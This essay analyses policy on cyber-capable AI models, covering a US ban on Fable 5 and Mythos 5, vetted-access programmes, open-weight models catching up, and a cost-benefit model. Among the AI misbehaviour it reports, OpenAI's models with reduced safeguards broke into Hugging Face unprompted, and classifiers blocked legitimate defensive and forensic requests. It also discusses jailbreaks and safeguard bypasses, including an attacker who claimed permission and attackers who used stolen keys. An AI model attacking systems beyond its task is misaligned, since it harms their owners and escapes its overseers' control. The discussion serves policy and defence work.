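The best argument for including Fable 5 in the order is that it is the same model as Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards. Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning a technique that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find one and use it before Anthropic can stop them, and let *M* be the marginal risk of Mythos 5. Even if Fable 5 adds nothing while its safeguards hold, its marginal risk is then roughly

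*p* × *M*

The government could reasonably have thought that *M* was large, but it had less reason to think that *p* was large. People inside and outside Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said the Amazon technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

*M* also fell quickly. GLM-5.3, whose parameters became public at the end of August, wrote Chrome exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. If the ban on Mythos 5 had still been in force in September, it would have kept much less from attackers than it did in June.

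Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four criteria, "capability gain", is close to marginal risk. A jailbreak scores low on it if weaker, widely available models can do what it unlocks, and high if it speeds up even experts. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain.

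A scale like this can go wrong if developers compare each model only with the one before it. If ten releases in a row each raise attackers' success by 10%, none of them looks alarming, but together they multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1^10).

### Whether a ban binds only defenders

Taken literally, the claim that prohibition no longer works is false of a complete shutdown, because criminals also lost Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris concedes that the shutdown also "inconvenienced" America's adversaries, but says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

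The claim is more accurate for a ban that applies only to foreigners, because a spy can lie about their nationality and a thief can use a customer's stolen access key. In October and early November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded attackers stealing keys to AI models and then using those keys to run the search for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

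The critics need to show that attackers have good substitutes, and that depends on which models attackers use. The FBI examined attackers' installations of ARTEX, the system of AI agents that Vapor Panda had used, and found that Chinese models were the most common, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026)).

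But ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT. A Chinese-speaking attacker used it with Claude Code agents to attack three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The man who broke into 14 companies also used closed models, as did most of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied.

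None of this evidence is representative, since the FBI's covers users of one tool and the logs come mostly from careless attackers. Still, a ban on closed models would probably hinder careless criminals most and have little effect on organised groups that already run DeepSeek.

If Saxe is right that attackers avoid closed models because developers monitor them and refuse requests, then the safeguards do some good, because they push attackers towards models that may be weaker. This is a reason to keep the safeguards. It suggests that a ban would add little to them, but not that restrictions are useless.

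Defenders also have substitutes, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout. Zack Korman, a cofounder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the open letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. They are at least in tension. If GPT-5.5 can do the same work as Fable 5, defenders lost little when Fable 5 went offline, but if it can't, attackers may have lost something too.

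The signatories could answer that Fable 5 was better for everyday programming and repair but, with its safeguards on, no better for attacks. That is plausible, and it would mean the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. But somebody would have to measure how much better Fable 5 was at repairing software, and an 18-day interruption is too short to show much.

### Stopping the spread and delaying it

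Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on their desktop computer. He may well be right that this is coming. But whether it happens in four months or four years matters a great deal to a hospital, so a policy that only slows the spread could still be worthwhile.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to take back something that people can copy. Its developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after attackers had misused it. Five weeks later, the FBI warned that the tool was still spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). An open-weight model would be just as hard to take back. Mythos 5 is different, because it runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, and nobody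 else is known to have its parameters.

A ban on a closed model might also slow the developers of open-weight ones. Moussouris says that Chinese models have improved quickly partly by training on American models' answers. If so, a developer without access to those models has less to train on, which somewhat weakens her claim that the controls did nothing. But the effect may be small, since Anthropic already bars Chinese firms, and those that evade the rule can use other American models.

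Governments can try to cause a longer delay by limiting access to chips. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) compares the Fable order with the controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022. Under those controls, Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, announced a rule to close that gap (BIS (2026)). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence under the rule to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power.

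It is too early to say whether this will delay Chinese models, and it can't affect the ones that people have already downloaded. It may also do less to slow further training of an existing model, because that normally takes less computing power than training a new one from scratch. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training.

Delay is also much less useful if defenders can't use the time. In the race described earlier between finding and fixing a flaw, defenders gained from a head start because they had the new tool and attackers did not. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, neither side had them. Defenders could still install patches for known flaws, but they couldn't use the new models to look for others. The partial release of 26 June partly solved this by giving selected defenders access again.

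Saxe draws a more radical conclusion from the spread of these models, which is that American companies should publish stronger open-weight models. He fears that most AI in democratic countries could end up running on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and that these models would be carrying out commands on important servers. He accepts that attackers would also benefit from American open-weight models, but thinks dependence on Chinese ones is a far greater risk.

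He may be right, but he doesn't estimate either risk, and the release would be permanent. If an American company published a model as good as Mythos 5 today, attackers wouldn't have to wait for a Chinese one to catch up.

### Telling harmful use from legitimate use

A criminal's request can look just like a hired tester's, and the OALABS attacker exploited this by claiming he had permission. Uren notes that in more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's model flagged one breach of the rules and Anthropic's flagged nine.

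Moussouris goes further, arguing that developers can't remove the dangerous ability without making the model worse at defence, because defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. In her view, Fable 5 was doing this kind of work in the Amazon report.

A request to chain several exploits together is still more suspicious than a request to check one function. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and its classifiers block the last two. They also block some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and its new classifier blocks even more legitimate work.

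Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will block 99 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

These mistakes are less serious than they sound, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and the user still gets an answer. Moussouris objects that this gives defenders a weaker model for their daily work. She adds that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5, which doesn't have the same limits.

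Even if a developer couldn't separate attackers from defenders, that alone wouldn't count against a ban. The developer would have to serve both or neither, and a cautious government might prefer neither. The critics need their other premises to explain why serving both is better. A developer can also look beyond the content of requests and find out who the user is, which is the basis of vetted access.

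Some critics would punish the people who misuse the tool rather than restrict the tool itself. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* describes this as Washington's usual policy. Punishment can work against criminals the police can arrest. Seven suspects in South Korea were arrested over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. Punishment does much less against a state's own hackers, because their government won't hand them over.

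### Encryption in the 1990s

Moussouris sees the order as a repeat of earlier mistakes. In the 1990s, US rules treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that others can't read it, as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but had to weaken it for most foreign customers, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption.

The government largely relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers went on supporting the old, weak ciphers, so the controls continued to leave people exposed. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. Someone who could interfere with a connection could trick a modern browser and server into using the weak encryption, and then break it.

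Moussouris says they led to a "wildfire of global exploitation". FREAK and Logjam are weaker evidence, because they show that a great many connections were open to attack but not how many people criminals robbed or spied on.

The Fable order resembles the encryption controls in two ways. Foreigners had other sources for what the United States was trying to withhold, and a rule aimed at foreigners also left Americans with worse tools. But strong encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model like Mythos 5 can also be used to break into their systems, so there is more to gain from keeping it from attackers. Such a model is also much harder to copy, because building one takes a large company and a great many chips, while a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics.

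The long-lasting harm is also less likely with a closed model. Nobody could update every server that still accepted the old ciphers, but Anthropic can loosen a classifier for every customer at once, and it restored Fable 5 within a day of the controls ending. Flaws that defenders failed to find while they had a weaker model could remain, though 18 days is a short time for that to happen.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

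The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", partly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered people who report vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. A researcher who wanted to send a working exploit to a company abroad, to prove that its product had a flaw, might have needed an export licence first. The embargo that Hyunwoo Kim negotiated for a Linux flaw in 2026 was supposed to last five days, and a licence could easily have taken longer.

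Moussouris helped renegotiate the controls as a member of the American delegation. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability reporting and incident response.

This is the closer precedent because the controls covered tools that both attackers and defenders use. In both cases, officials also seem to have underestimated how often security work involves foreigners. A team that repairs an open-source project may have members in ten countries, and an order based on nationality would divide the team. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* similarly notes that many developers of such software are not US citizens.

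But the Wassenaar members narrowed their controls rather than abandoning them, which suggests that a badly written restriction can be fixed by rewriting it. The Commerce Department would find it harder to narrow a control on an AI model in this way. A researcher who sends an exploit to a software company knows why they are sending it and can show that the exemption applies, but a developer whose model receives 100,000 requests has to guess the purpose of each one unless it has checked who the users are.

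The controls also differed in how people could challenge them. The Wassenaar text was public, so experts could point to the wording that caused problems. Anthropic received a letter that didn't explain the concern in detail, and the signatories had to argue against a case they had mostly not seen. But the order lasted 18 days, while the Wassenaar members took four years to agree the exemptions.

### Whether the ban cost more than it gained

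The ban's clearest harms were disruption and uncertainty. Anthropic said it had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security and didn't sign the open letter, thought cutting off access so abruptly would create "chaos", according to Poireault. Companies also learned that they could lose a model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their defences around something else, perhaps a Chinese model that nobody can switch off.

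The loss to security is harder to judge, because finding flaws was often not what held defenders back. In November 2026 AI was still finding flaws in old code faster than many organisations could deal with them. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had an outage in an internal communications system while patching one such flaw, and that Senator Mark Warner said the pace was putting "tremendous strain" on systems. An organisation with a thousand unrepaired flaws doesn't lose much if it can't look for more for 18 days, but it loses more if it was using the model to write and test the repairs.

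The government got a stricter classifier and several promises. Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks to them quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It might have agreed to much of this anyway, since it had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. But according to Bove, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the order probably gave officials some extra leverage.

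The shutdown itself probably did little for security. The Fable 5 bypass in the Amazon report gave access to abilities that a downloadable model already had, and Anthropic considered the other bypasses reported by the end of June minor too. Mythos 5 was more dangerous, but only a small group of vetted partners could use it before the shutdown, and the government had reported no misuse by them. Researchers at CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

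## The argument for controlled access

The partial release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an example of *controlled access*, which means giving a capability to vetted users, under conditions, before or instead of general release. Supporters of controlled access agree with the critics of prohibition that attackers will eventually get equally good models, but they want defenders to have them first.

Their argument has four premises:

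- The newest capability is not yet widespread, so attackers can't simply download it.
- Defenders who get it early can repair the systems that matter most before attackers catch up.
- Vetting and monitoring let in enough defenders and keep out enough attackers.
- The delay costs the people who have to wait less than it saves.

Controlled access gives defenders no extra time if attackers can already download an equally good model. It only postpones the attacks, without reducing the damage, if defenders find flaws but don't repair them.

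### Checking users before or after

Saxe would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to deal with attackers. He thinks defenders should concentrate on the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers in, such as exposed administration pages, logins without a second factor and outdated software.

Controlled access also relies on monitoring, but the developer identifies users before they start work. Under Saxe's proposal, an attacker can start at once and loses access when the developer notices. That may be too late for exploit writing. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, and an exploit still works after the developer closes the account used to write it. Vetting users beforehand makes such misuse harder, but it also makes every honest user wait for approval.

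For most work, the companies already do something close to what Saxe wants. Anyone can pay to use GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The disagreement is about the requests those safeguards block, such as writing a chain of exploits. OpenAI wants to answer these requests only for customers it has vetted.

### The idea before 2026

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued for using this kind of delay in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, so only a few companies have one. Costs then fall until many others can build one. Toner called the interval an "adaptation buffer". She thought stopping the spread permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, and that society should instead use the interval to prepare.

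In the same year the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*. Developers would promote access to low-risk cyber tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Some defenders would still get the riskiest tools, so that they could prepare for attackers who obtain something similar.

Differential access is one way to use an adaptation buffer. Others, such as installing old patches, need no new model at all.

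OpenAI started its own programme for similar reasons. *Trusted Access for Cyber* predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available, and announced a pilot to get OpenAI's best models to defenders first. By August 2026 OpenAI was calling the period a "defender's window". Its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the window as brief and the advantage as "potentially temporary". The company wants governments to require model developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to deal with decades-old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, which early access to a model doesn't fix.

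### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

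On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them mainly for how many people depend on their code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

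In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger scheme, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. All three tiers include the Mythos models. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer with a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only organisations Anthropic had picked could use a Mythos model.

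The checks get stricter as the work gets more dangerous. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants to write exploits must provide further evidence, such as a certified security programme, testers with recognised qualifications, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can instead show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two qualified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the top tier together.

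For some of the security controls, such as background checks on staff, applicants only have to attest that they comply, so the vetting partly depends on their honesty. Anthropic's systems enforce other controls directly, and keep a company's access off if its login settings don't meet the rules.

Approval loosens the cyber safeguards but doesn't remove the rules. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It also keeps customers' data by default so that its staff can review what the automated monitoring flags. A hospital may not want an AI company to store details of its security weaknesses, and Anthropic lets some organisations opt out. It is also preparing to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

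### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for general defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and exploit writing. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Some of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification |
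| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, exploit writing | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | As for Red Team, plus review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity check, hardware security key for individuals |
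| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, exploit writing | Separate approval, stronger verification |

The two Daybreak tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. Filters screen cyber requests to OpenAI's public models, and the models are also trained to refuse some themselves. Blue access removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the trained refusals. On a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or building an exploit chain, Sol answered 1.5% in its ordinary version and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, answered 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often a model answers, not whether its answers work.

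Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November, requires another approval on top of Red. OpenAI classifies the model as Critical, the same level as Astra. In tests on the Linux kernel, it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same search system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tried the model in a mock power plant, where it found two unknown flaws in software that engineers use for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. The flaws could expose the settings that determine when a breaker trips. OpenAI adjusted the safeguards after the test.

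Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from attacking the wrong target unprompted. In July, OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. In tests without a special prompt, it left services outside those limits alone 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If real work resembled the tests, 10,000 tasks would lead to about 7 attacks on the wrong system instead of about 550. That is a large improvement, but 7 attacks would still matter to the owners of those systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI also added monitoring and made the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work.

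### Who gets in and who waits

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the roughly 200 members Glasswing had at the time would be 0.2% of it, and the roughly 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces Daybreak had in early September would be 2%.

Supporters can reply that a few software companies protect everybody else. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital benefits without ever using the model. Mosk's finding that disclosures roughly doubled at 13 firms with early access partly supports this. But the hospital still has to install the fix, and Microsoft can't see whether the hospital has reused an administrator's password or left an old server connected to the internet.

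Smaller organisations therefore need help with their own systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and power utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI hopes they will use the full amount within six months. It has also started a training pilot for a small initial group with MS-ISAC, a body that helps thousands of American public organisations with security. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's behalf if the customer sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. For a clinic with one IT administrator, this is probably more useful than direct access.

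Volunteer maintainers can apply as individuals, but they have to identify themselves and pay for a plan, and OpenAI also requires a hardware security key. Someone who maintains a project under a pseudonym might refuse to identify themselves. There is also little money for the work that follows. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, but the credits only cover use of the model and don't pay maintainers for their time.

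Controlled access may serve some small states better than others. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the company's users. Nearly all of these are American allies or close partners. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. A hospital with honest staff and good security could therefore fail to qualify because of its government.

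Vetting also works badly in an emergency. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. A company that applied for Anthropic's lowest tier at the start of a similar intrusion might get its answer as the attackers were finishing. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman advises companies to get their teams approved, and to practise, before an incident. This is sensible, but the organisations with the fewest staff are the least likely to do it.

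Some defenders who are given access still find the tools too restricted. In August many of them were getting frequent refusals from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and then to Blue users. But OpenAI's help page, which by then also covered the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, still listed only standard safeguards for both models on Blue. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch found researchers who think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models. "Disadvantage" seems too strong, since a defender can download the same open-weight model and use Blue as well, but these researchers do lose the lead over attackers that controlled access is supposed to give them.

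### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets the strongest protection, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in the industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now an AI company's decision about access can also put one ahead of or behind its rivals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion, and applicants it rejects can only reapply.

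OpenAI have made a similar complaint about narrow schemes. Their researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), and their action plan that month argued against limiting advanced models to a small group of approved organisations (TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*). But any company that doesn't release a model to everyone has to choose who gets it, and OpenAI have done so too. They started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and later restricted GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers.

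Having more than one company to apply to helps applicants a little, because a defender that one company turns down may be accepted by the other. For example, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Attackers also get a second chance. If each company independently rejects 90% of attackers who apply, 19% of those who try both will be accepted by at least one (1 − 0.9²).

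Common rules would reduce both problems. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Aspen Digital wants the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to bring models, tools and training to infrastructure operators through existing government councils. Elected governments have a better claim than AI companies to decide which hospitals get access first. But governments can also be slow or arbitrary, and a government issued the June order that shut down Fable 5 for 18 days.

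### Stolen accounts, stolen models and imitation

Accounts are the easiest thing to steal. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 users with access to a restricted model, and each user has a one in a thousand chance of losing control of their account in a year. An attacker would have a 99.3% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.999^5000). Developers should therefore expect some thefts and limit what a thief can do.

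Anthropic's lowest tier allows access keys for software only if they expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it allows none. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Both companies ban customers from passing access on without permission. These measures would make it much harder to run a month-long campaign on stolen keys, as one hacktivist did, but a thief might still have time to write a few exploits before the developer closes the account.

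Theft of the model's parameters would be far worse, because the developer couldn't take them back. Customers in these programmes never receive a copy of the model, so vetting more of them doesn't directly create more copies to steal. Even under a ban, the parameters could be stolen unless the developer deleted them. The risk of theft is therefore mostly a reason for the developer to protect its computers, whichever release policy it follows.

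A rival can also train a model on a restricted model's answers. With controlled access, fewer people can collect those answers, and the developer can search stored data for signs of bulk collection. It is unclear how much this slows rivals. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public and bars Chinese firms from its models, but in less than five months Z.ai nearly matched it at writing exploits. Z.ai may have trained on other models' answers, or it may not have needed them.

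### When an open-weight model catches up

An open-weight release can end the delay that controlled access provides, even if nobody breaks a rule. Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead in exploit writing until GLM-5.3 became downloadable. That lead was long enough to help an organisation that installs fixes in two months, but not one that needs six.

New closed models can open a new lead over open-weight models. GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no public evidence that an open-weight model can match it. If defenders repair those flaws now, they will be better off when an open-weight model catches up. But they will then have to start a new round of repairs every few months, and many are still working through the last one.

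The argument also implies that restrictions should expire. Once attackers can download a model with the same abilities, keeping defenders away from the older closed model protects nobody. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it opened the Mythos models to individual applicants less than six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3. Neither company seems to have promised to loosen restrictions at a set point, such as when an open-weight model reaches the same score in independent tests. Such a promise would make it easier to tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

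### Whether developers profit from scarcity

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that dangerous models are coming and also sell defences against them. Some of Glasswing's first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could gain customers from early access. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that AI attacks would become far more widespread within months, and OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme a week later.

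The programme offers access and services, not cash, as Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) points out. It presumably costs OpenAI less than its stated value. A water utility that builds its security around Daybreak may have to start paying when the subsidy ends.

On the other hand, a company interested only in revenue could sell its strongest model to everyone, whereas OpenAI say that a purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Both companies have also let in many more users over time, which is hard to explain if they wanted to keep access scarce, although more users also bring more sales. Their motives may matter less than whether outsiders can check the results, and Aspen Digital note that Anthropic didn't publish the raw data behind Glasswing's early findings.

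### Graham's forecast

Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said in April 2026 that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread within six months to two years. That means between October 2026 and April 2028, counting from the launch of Glasswing.

GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploit writing in Anthropic's tests, was downloadable by the end of August, slightly before the early end of this range. The evidence is less clear for whole attacks, because Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones by mid-August, but less reliably than Mythos Preview. Within five months, a criminal could therefore download a model that wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, but no downloadable model had matched its reliability over a long attack in public tests.

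In June Anthropic made a narrower forecast, that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. This moved the latest date from April 2028 to June 2027. The forecast was also about something slightly different, because a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can be Mythos-class without being downloadable.

Graham's forecast was reasonable as a rough guide, but it would have misled anyone who planned around the midpoint of its range, about 15 months. Anthropic itself seems to have expected a longer delay than it got for the ability that worried people most in April.

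### Signs that a delay was used well

The benefit of delaying attackers' access to a model is better measured by how many of the flaws it can find have been removed from working machines by the time attackers get it than by how many flaws defenders have found. A flaw that nobody repairs is as useful to attackers as before. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, for example, a tester could have run it on the software that hospitals and utilities were using that week and counted how many of the flaws it found had been known to defenders for months. A high count would mean that much of the delay had been wasted.

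Nobody seems to have published such a test, but there are partial figures. On 25 October, Patch the Planet's public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted 466 of the programme's 679 patches, equal to about 23% of the findings and far more than the 37 that projects had merged in June. But not every finding is a serious flaw, and the dashboard doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

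Hurried patches can also break things. Exame reports that Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 merged changes and found 21 regressions, where a change broke something that used to work. None broke a security protection, according to the company. A few bad updates could still make operators slower to install the next one, which would use up some of the time controlled access gained.

The clearest success so far is small. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. This is better evidence than a count of old bugs because attackers were using the flaws.

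Repair times across the economy should also fall if the delay is working. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw that CISA lists as used by attackers rose instead, from 32 days to 43, though this may be because the flaws were harder to fix or more numerous.

The companies could easily get stronger evidence. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are running late because of high demand, so some applicants have to wait anyway. If Anthropic used a lottery to decide the order of equally qualified applicants, it could compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups had repaired after three months. This would avoid the main weakness of the study of Glasswing's partners, which was that Anthropic had picked them.

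## Planning as if adversaries already have the capability

Controlling access to a model stops helping once attackers can get an equally good one, and nobody can be sure when that happens. Criminals don't disclose which models they run on their own servers, and a published test of a downloadable model can be out of date six weeks later. Officials and hospital managers still have to set budgets and deadlines despite this uncertainty.

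### Assuming a breach

Security teams handle similar doubts through a practice called *assume breach*. They run a network as if an intruder were already inside, whether or not they have seen signs of one.

A *planning assumption* is a proposition that people act on for safety's sake, whether or not they think it is true. At the company with the invoice flaw, the security manager may think it 95% likely that nobody has used the flaw. If she assumes a breach for planning purposes, she still moves the customer database to a part of the network that the web server can't reach, keeps a backup offline and looks through the logs for strange logins.

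The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* tells organisations how to prepare for misuse of the models' ability to find and exploit flaws, even though the agency had no indication that anyone was misusing it.

Problems start when people mistake a planning assumption for a finding. If the security manager tells her board that the company assumes an intruder is inside its network, the board shouldn't conclude that someone has broken in. Similarly, an agency that tells hospitals to assume attackers have the best AI models has not provided evidence that they do. The advice could be sound even if no attacker had such a model.

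### Two decisions from one probability

Let *p* be the probability that adversaries have a dangerous capability. This probability affects whether organisations should harden their systems and whether a government should restrict the models that provide the capability. The costs and benefits below are invented.

Hardening costs 10 and averts a loss of 100 if adversaries have the capability. On average it averts 100*p*, so it is worthwhile if

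100*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.1

Restricting the models gains 50 if adversaries lack the capability, and nothing if they already have it. Either way it costs defenders 10, because they lose a useful tool. It is worthwhile if

50(1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* < 0.8

The table shows the average net benefit of each decision, including a version in which the restriction costs defenders 30.

| Decision | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
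|---|---|---|---|
| Harden (cost 10) | −5 | 50 | 80 |
| Restrict (cost 10) | 37.5 | 10 | −5 |
| Restrict (cost 30) | 17.5 | −10 | −25 |

At *p* = 0.6, adversaries probably have the capability, but there is still a 40% chance that restricting the models would keep it from them. If the loss to defenders from restriction is 10, the government should both restrict the models and harden its defences. If the loss is 30, restriction is justified only when *p* is below 0.4, rather than 0.8, so the government should only harden its defences.

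Two officials can therefore agree about what attackers have and still disagree about a ban, because they differ on how much it would hurt defenders. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about this. When a restriction would do defenders little harm, an official who puts *p* at 0.2 should make the same two decisions as one who puts it at 0.7, so they don't need to agree on *p* first.

The example treats the two decisions as separate, but hardening also reduces the gain from restriction, since attackers can do less damage to a hardened network. If hardening cut that gain from 50 to 25, a restriction that costs 10 would be worthwhile only if *p* were below 0.6. A government that expected every hospital to patch quickly would have less reason to restrict anything, but few governments can expect that.

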